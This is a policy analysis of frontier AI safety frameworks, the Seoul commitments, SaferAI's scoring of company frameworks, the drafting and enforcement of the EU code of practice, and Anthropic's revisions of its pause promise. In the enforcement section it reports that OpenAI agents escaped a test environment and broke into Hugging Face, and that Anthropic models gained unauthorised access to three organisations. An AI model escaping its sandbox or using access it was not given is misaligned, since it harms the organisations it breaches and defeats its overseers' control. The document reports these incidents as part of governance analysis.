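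AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Each company's framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The company would also monitor how close its models were to the thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

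The Seoul commitment was stronger than anything governments had promised at Bletchley, because keeping it could require a company to give up a product. But its strength depends on a threshold the company chooses. One company could set its threshold at a hundred deaths and another at a million, and both would have made the same commitment.

The commitments leave most procedural details to each signatory. A company decides which risks count as severe, how to test for them, and who makes the final decision. It can define a threshold by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. One useful constraint is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies should also seek advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered, but only "as appropriate".

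Outsiders have a role in three parts of the Seoul commitments. The companies affirmed that they would follow current best practices, including external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. They agreed to consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate" when assessing risks. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their models' risks, their frameworks and their compliance. The words "if at all" allow a company to keep this promise by stating that no outsider is involved. The commitment to external red-teaming has no such qualification, but the drafters did not specify which models it covers, when the tests take place or what follows from a bad result.

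Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added Nvidia, the California start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed, but 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, made similar commitments in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought those commitments might help companies in different countries converge on the same practices.

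### Three thresholds and what they trigger

The companies chose different risks to cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares some of their choices. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and has put nuclear and radiological weapons in a category for further research. Google DeepMind covers all of these weapons and also harmful manipulation. Cohere declined to cover nuclear risks or self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them too immature.

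Thresholds also differ, for example among the first framework versions that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI issued after Seoul. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were revising existing policies, while Meta was publishing its first.

| Framework | One threshold | What the company does | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | Limits access to a small number of experts, and stops development if safeguards fail | Whether attackers could already do this by other means |
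| Google DeepMind, version 2.0, February 2025 | AI speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Strengthens security against theft of the model | How large a speed-up is "substantial" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Halts further development | Whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards |

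The Google DeepMind and OpenAI thresholds can be compared because both concern the speed of AI research. An AI system that let a company do 12 months of research in six would reach Google DeepMind's threshold, and Google DeepMind should then protect the model better. The system would reach OpenAI's threshold for a halt only if it cut the same research to about ten weeks. OpenAI also has a lower level, called High, that calls for safeguards without a halt. Google DeepMind would act earlier, but OpenAI would eventually have to do more, so neither threshold is clearly stricter.

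Meta's threshold depends on what other companies have released. If a competitor's model can already carry out the break-in, an equally capable model from Meta does not "uniquely" enable it, and Meta does not have to act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta with the only thresholds defined by outcomes, but judged the trigger for safeguards too high.

The companies disagree about what counts as severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In August 2025, xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far more cautious, but xAI attached a weaker action to it, saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

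### How the frameworks scored

An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the pledge but complained that people paid almost no attention to what companies' existing policies contained or whether companies followed them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what the policies contained, scoring 12 signatories' frameworks against 65 criteria. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

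The criteria drew on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and had four equally weighted parts. For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero meant the company had not mentioned the subject, while 50 meant it had covered the subject reasonably well but left important gaps. A statement that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

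| Part of the framework | Highest score | Median | Score for copying the best of every framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33 per cent, followed by G42 with 24 and Meta with 21. Cohere was last with 8. Anthropic's narrow lead comes from its governance score. On the other three parts, OpenAI averages about 33 per cent and Anthropic about 29, so giving governance less weight would put OpenAI first.

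Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. This is a serious weakness, because the Seoul text called for thresholds that people could assess. Google DeepMind, for example, linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining that phrase.

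Stelling and colleagues also scored several kinds of outside scrutiny. G42 received 90 per cent for promising annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic received 75 per cent for promising reviews about once a year, in which reviewers would check whether it had followed its procedures but not whether its safeguards worked. Companies were more reluctant to let outsiders repeat their tests of a model's capabilities. Anthropic scored highest on this, at 50 per cent, and even its commitment was discretionary. All 12 companies scored zero on whether they promised to let external evaluators write their reports without interference.

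These scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A company can score badly because its framework is short, even if its private practices are good, and it can score well on detailed promises that it breaks. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They also scored whether a company had described a process, not how good the process was, so a company could score well with a threshold that no dangerous model would reach.

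The ranking also depends on the choice of evidence. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts work such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as the study discloses. A low score does not show that a company broke the Seoul commitments, since no signatory had agreed to meet the standards of the nuclear industry.

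### Who published a framework

Companies had until 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit, to publish their frameworks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frameworks, shows 11 companies that published by about that time: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's document was a draft, and the company issued the final version in August. Nvidia published its framework slightly late. By March, the total in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had reached 12.

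Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

In December 2025, METR listed six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The same six were missing around March 2026, when Stelling and colleagues revised their study.

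There is less evidence for later in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Mistral an F for its safety framework, which suggests that there was still little or nothing to grade. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, received a D-. Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, received the same grade, so the D- does not show that Zhipu had published a framework.

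Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source work (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argued that businesses can add the safety controls they need because anyone can download and modify its models. This is a reasonable point about who should install safeguards, but it does not excuse Mistral from its promise to publish a framework. Meta had also released models for anyone to download, and it published a framework. The Seoul text sets no penalty for failing to publish one.

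### Whether companies should set their own thresholds

The main defence of this arrangement is that the science was immature. The drafters relied on this defence when they let companies change their approach because of "the evolving state of the science" if they published their reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, starting with the original from September 2023.

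In 2024, nobody had a settled way to measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, so a common threshold might have measured the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that companies needed frameworks because conventional risk management may be inadequate for some of these risks. It has also warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Letting companies experiment may also produce ideas for others to copy. For example, xAI published a five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and Naver promised to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold.

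Immature science may explain why companies score poorly on analysing risks and setting limits, but not why they score poorly on governance. A company that copied the best of every framework would still get only 39 per cent for analysing risks and setting limits, so adequate methods may not exist yet. The same company would get 75 per cent for governance, where the median is 20 per cent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had internal auditors and senior risk officers, yet seven of the 12 AI companies scored zero on internal audit and eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer.

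Critics object that each company judges its own compliance. It sets the threshold, tests the model, interprets the result and decides whether to continue. It also has the most to lose from a strict interpretation when a valuable model approaches the threshold. OpenAI's leaders make the company's final decisions, though a board committee can reverse them. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions.

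Voluntary testing already had a poor record when the companies signed. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

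The objection has become stronger since then. In July 2026, Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute has campaigned for years for tougher action on AI risk, so its reviewers are not neutral. However, Anthropic publicly explained why it had removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

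California has since given these frameworks some legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues considered it legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer, since a company that wrote that it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate its framework by not pausing.

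## How the EU code of practice was drafted, signed and put into effect

The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, whereas California gave legal force to frameworks that companies had already written. The Act briefly states the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts then wrote a code of practice explaining how a company could meet those duties, and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025. The code covers outside testing in more detail than the G7 code or the Seoul commitments do. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

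### Why the AI Act needed a code

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models late in the process. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes the result as a bare minimum that left much of the content to be settled by guidance, soft law and the courts.

Article 53 applies to every provider, meaning a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model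 has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, but Article 55 doesn't specify who should do it. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, mentions both internal and independent external testing without requiring either.

Article 56 made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, responsible for getting a code written. The code was due by 2 May 2025 and had to cover the duties in both articles, including the types of systemic risk and the procedures for managing them. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could impose common rules itself. Companies therefore had a reason to take part, since they could expect more influence over a code than over the Commission's own rules.

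Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a study by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, gives a less flattering explanation for the code. It argues that legislators weakened the binding duties during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 and left important safeguards on fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary text. Both explanations could be true, since a code is easier to update than a law and also let legislators postpone a dispute they had no time to settle.

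Signing the code has limited legal effect. The preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", though MediaLaws claims that signatories gain a presumption of compliance with the Act. A company can cite the code when the AI Office asks how it meets its duties, but the AI Office can still find that it has breached them.

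### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office invited people to take part on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the opening online meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included AI developers, businesses that use their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risk, and governance.

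The AI Office appointed the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, who was then leading the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Participants could comment, but only the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text.

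The procedure resembled a single negotiating text, except that the chairs never asked the participants to accept or reject the finished version. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged whether the code was adequate, and each company decided whether to sign it. A writers' association had no part in either decision, so its rejection of the code could embarrass the drafters but could not block it.

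The timetable was tight. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, and the working groups started discussing it four days later. Participants had about two weeks to comment in writing. The chairs received 354 submissions and had roughly three weeks to read them and rewrite the text before publishing the second draft on 19 December. Participants had until 15 January to comment on that draft, a period that included Christmas. The third draft came on 11 March, about three weeks later than planned, and comments were due on 30 March.

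The final text missed the May deadline by nearly ten weeks. MediaLaws reports that drafting paused because of criticism of the third draft, and that consultations with providers followed. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that companies were meanwhile pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act itself, and that the Commission refused.

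### How participants could be heard

Participants had several ways to influence the drafts, but these varied in how much a person could say.

| Channel | Who could use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments | All participants | About two to four weeks for each draft |
| Polls during meetings | Working group members | The chairs chose the questions |
| Written questions | Working group members | The AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes |
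| Speaking in a meeting | About ten preselected people | Members had to apply in advance |
| Provider workshops | Companies that make general-purpose models | Closed to everyone else |
| Civil society workshop | Civil society groups | Held once, after the third draft |

According to MediaLaws, each working group had about 300 members, so ten speakers were about 3 per cent of the group. Even if nobody spoke twice in the three rounds, about nine in ten members never spoke. Corporate Europe Observatory found that some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before participants had seen the document under discussion. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat, but they could respond to speakers with emojis.

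Voting on questions saved time, but it favoured concerns that many people already shared. A specialist who had noticed a flaw in one copyright clause would need enough other members to understand it and vote for a question about it. Organising support was also difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards.

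Written comments were probably the best way to raise a detailed objection. The chairs received 427 submissions in the initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Oliver and colleagues wrote that this feedback had led to "substantial changes", but their opening statement doesn't connect any change to a particular comment. The effect of the polls is just as hard to trace. The best evidence of influence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which compared some companies' lobbying papers with later drafts.

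### The dispute over provider workshops

The first workshop for model providers took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The Commission justified these meetings by calling providers the code's "main addressees". Article 56 also treats providers differently from civil society and academics. The AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while the others "may support the process". In its complaint, MediaLaws says Article 56 calls for the "involvement of all interested parties", but the text it reprints requires only that the code take due account of those parties' needs and interests.

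The reported invitation list had just over 30 companies, nearly half of them American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that all participants would receive minutes of the workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received them. If so, other participants did not know what arguments were made in the workshops and could not answer them.

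Civil society groups seem to have been invited to a dedicated workshop, though MediaLaws also claims they were not invited to any. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced plans for one, and Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took place. She said the organisers told civil society groups there that only minor changes were still possible.

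Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were fewer than a tenth of the roughly 400 organisations approved to take part, but this mattered little because participants did not vote on the text. A company could explain its objections directly to the people writing the next draft, while most other participants had to submit a form.

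There were practical reasons to meet providers separately. They know how long an evaluation takes and which documents they can produce, and they may not want to discuss security weaknesses in front of competitors and several hundred strangers, although they did meet in front of one another. These reasons justify some private meetings but not withholding the minutes, since officials could have removed trade secrets from them.

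Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the three consultants that helped the AI Office with meetings and, according to its sources, summarised participants' comments. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of another, the think tank CEPS. A specialist in public management told the group that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants. The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

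Companies also had help from outside the formal process. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* claimed that leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. These accounts suggest that companies had more opportunity to influence the code, but whether they succeeded depends on what happened to particular provisions.

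### Three obligations from draft to draft

| Obligation | First and second drafts, 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Independent experts assess the riskiest models | Independent assessment before release, unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Independent tests of the model for each systemic risk, with two defined exceptions |
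| Systemic risks | Large-scale illegal discrimination is on the main list | Discrimination becomes a risk "for potential consideration" | Four risks that every signatory must assess; a wider search must consider fundamental rights |
| Copyright in datasets from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |

Companies had some success with all three obligations, but much less with external evaluation than with the other two.

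#### External evaluation

A representative of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation, though far less than the copyright measures. Meta argued publicly that the draft code went beyond the AI Act, and Google and Microsoft made the same argument in confidential papers to member states. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The companies had a reasonable legal point about outside testing, because Article 55 doesn't specify who must test.

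The chairs kept the requirement for an outside test in the third draft but allowed an exception for a model that "can be deemed sufficiently safe". The draft referred to a detailed measure for the conditions, so the exception was narrower than this phrase suggests. But if a company could decide for itself that its model qualified, it could avoid the test by assuming the model was safe.

Under the final text, companies must have qualified outsiders test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside testing if its model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a reference model whose risks the company has good reason to consider acceptable. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and did not find one, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as an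 added source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The AI Office can check both exceptions more easily than "sufficiently safe". But the third draft called for outsiders to assess systemic risk, partly through model evaluations, while the final text requires them only to evaluate the model. An outside laboratory could therefore satisfy the requirement by testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, without judging whether the company's conclusions about the risk are sound.

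The drafting principles help explain the code's detail and its exceptions. Oliver and colleagues wanted measures specific enough for a company to understand how to meet them, and "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention", but not excessively burdensome for their purpose. The exception for a company that searches for qualified evaluators and finds none probably reflects a shortage of them. Without the exception, a company could be unable to release a model because nobody was available to test it.

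The final code addresses all five details of an operational procedure, which none of the texts from Asilomar to Seoul did. The company must arrange the test before it releases a model with systemic risk, and the evaluator must have suitable expertise and security. On method, the code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. The company may proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, and it must send the AI Office a report that includes any available reports from external evaluators.

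The consequence is still the weakest of these details, because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it did under the Seoul commitments. It also chooses the evaluator and may pay for the work. The AI Office can object to the criteria or the evaluator, but it might not see the report until the model is about to go on sale.

#### Systemic risks and fundamental rights

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated the risks that companies had to assess from "additional risks for consideration", which carried a weaker obligation. Large-scale illegal discrimination stayed among the risks that companies had to assess.

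Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that discrimination should move to the optional group. The third draft made this change, so companies would need to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission expressing "great concern".

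The best evidence that lobbying changed the code is that the companies asked for discrimination to be moved, and the next draft moved it. But the chairs may have done this because of the AI Act, whose provisions they wrote had mainly guided them on the code's scope. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and a crude hiring tool can discriminate as badly as an advanced model. However, the same definition also lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that can make a risk systemic, so the Act didn't require the change.

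In the final code, every signatory must assess the risks of weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, considering five areas that include fundamental rights. This partly met the objection to the third draft. A company must consider whether its model threatens fundamental rights, but it first decides whether any threat it finds is systemic. The chairs also removed automated AI research as a separate item on the list, so the risks they removed were not only those that mattered to human rights groups.

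The Commission's public statements do not make the same distinction. When enforcement began, it listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A signatory that assessed only the four would risk the AI Office reading the text differently.

#### Copyright

The employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The first two drafts called for due diligence on datasets obtained from third parties, so a company would have had to check whether the supplier had collected them lawfully. Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would reverse the burden of proof, because a developer would have to demonstrate its compliance before anyone had shown a breach.

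The third draft simplified the copyright chapter but also required less of companies. It replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and replaced a prohibition on uses of the model that infringed copyright with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The Commission described the chapter as keeping the core measures "in a simplified and clearer form".

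EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, noted that the final text has five copyright measures. The third draft had six, including one on datasets obtained from others, which was dropped. The code requires a company to avoid known piracy sites when it collects text from the web, but not to check whether a supplier used those sites. Ordinary copyright law still applies in both cases.

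The third draft weakened the second draft's protections for copyright holders, but the final version strengthened them in part. It requires companies to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent a model from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service.

Writers had also wanted a list of every work used in training, because without one an author often can't tell whether they have grounds for complaint. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that the code does not cover publishing information about training data. The Commission addressed that duty in a separate template, which asks for a summary.

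### Who signed and why Meta refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists two exceptions: Meta, which did not sign, and "X", meaning Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had already published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments. By not signing the code, it avoided promising the AI Office that it would write and apply that framework in a particular way.

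xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreaching. This position is coherent, since the chapters deal with separate duties, but it left xAI to show by other means how it met the duties on transparency and copyright. Google had similar worries about copyright, trade secrets and delays to new products, and signed anyway.

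The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it has to do considerable work to show compliance in another way, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggested that such companies compare their measures with those in the code, and warned that they might receive more requests for information.

Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, but they need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral received an F from the Future of Life Institute, but it could therefore have met the requirement with a framework that the institute's reviewers never saw.

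The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the code as adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The Commission accepted the code without performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate". The second draft included some examples, but the chairs dropped them from the third and told participants not to expect any in the final version. Without indicators, it is harder to compare how well two signatories carry out the same measure.

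### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts would support enforcement, and that the office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

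The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he may have had more direct knowledge of the requests. One set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

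Mätzler concluded that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. This supports the view that the code also sets expectations for companies that have not signed.

The questions on safety became more pressing after July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that both companies and several Chinese companies had received requests for information (Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026)). The AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's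 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Some lawyers doubted that the AI Act applied, because the incidents happened during testing and the Act covers models on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies could contest this reading in court.

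Signing the code could matter here because the Act might not cover risk management while a model is being developed. The third draft already committed signatories to start assessing systemic risks at that stage, and to have processes for reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a final text with the same broad approach, so they agreed to manage risks during development. But the Commission enforces the Act, and it is unclear whether it could fine a signatory for breaking a commitment that the Act does not require.

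On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first requests and reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them. She added that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, the companies may lack the monitoring they need to meet a duty to report incidents.

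Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging EU leaders to move beyond information requests to model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories, including Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, argued that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. With 36 people in its evaluation unit, the AI Office could probably verify such claims for a few models at a time.

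Drafting continued in a different form in October 2026, when the EU published a report on Commitment 8, under which companies assign responsibility for systemic risk. The code already divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, but the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that this part most needed clarification. The report draws on legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries to produce a detailed checklist. This guidance may well be needed, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored lacked internal audit, one form of assurance.

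### Whether the code went too far or gave too much away

Industry's complaint that the code goes beyond the AI Act is strongest on external evaluation. In Lisbon, Virkkunen called the use of outside experts to test very capable models an obligation under the Act, but Article 55 doesn't state one. The Commission could argue that the obligation is implied, because evaluations must reflect "the state of the art" and the best current practice includes outside testers. That argument is plausible, but it turns an option mentioned in a recital into a legal requirement, and a company that refused the code on legal grounds could fairly object.

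The broader complaint is weaker. Article 56 provides for a code with "measures, procedures and modalities", so legislators clearly expected it to contain details that were not in the Act. A code that only repeated Article 55 would have left companies to guess what the AI Office wanted, and many of them had asked for clearer rules. Calling the code too prescriptive also does not show that it requires something the Act does not.

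Civil society groups say that the chairs gave way to companies, and the evidence for this is much stronger on discrimination and copyright than on external evaluation. On both discrimination and copyright, companies asked for a weaker provision and the next draft contained one, although the Act's definition of systemic risk may also explain the change on discrimination. The final text restored only part of what the second draft had required. Companies also resisted external evaluation and won exceptions, but the requirement survived in a form that outsiders can understand and the AI Office can check.

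The campaigners' focus on workshops may also be slightly misplaced. Holding as many workshops for civil society as for companies would have helped these groups make better arguments, but it wouldn't have given them the same power to refuse. Google and Meta both threatened not to sign during the drafting, and a code without the largest developers would have achieved little. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, but the drafters didn't need its signature.

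That power is smaller now that the Commission can enforce the Act against companies that have not signed. Meta still has to evaluate its most capable models and reduce their systemic risks. If the Commission fined it for using only internal testers, Meta could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which would have to decide whether Article 55 requires outside evaluation.

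## How companies revise their safety frameworks

A company that signs the EU code cannot change the code's wording by itself, but it can rewrite its own safety framework at any time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that seven of the twelve developers with frameworks have issued at least two labelled versions. Anthropic has issued nine, more than any other developer. In February 2026 it removed the best-known promise in its policy, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

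### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the corresponding level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

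The promise had a clear consequence and a fairly clear trigger, but Anthropic would judge for itself which level a model had reached and whether its safeguards were adequate. It also left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined.

Anthropic first loosened the promise in version 2.0, in October 2024. If a model needed the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve faster or simpler substitutes that gave the same assurance. In the changelog, however, Anthropic described itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Zhu counts this as a weakening that a reader could not have learned about from the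 company's own account.
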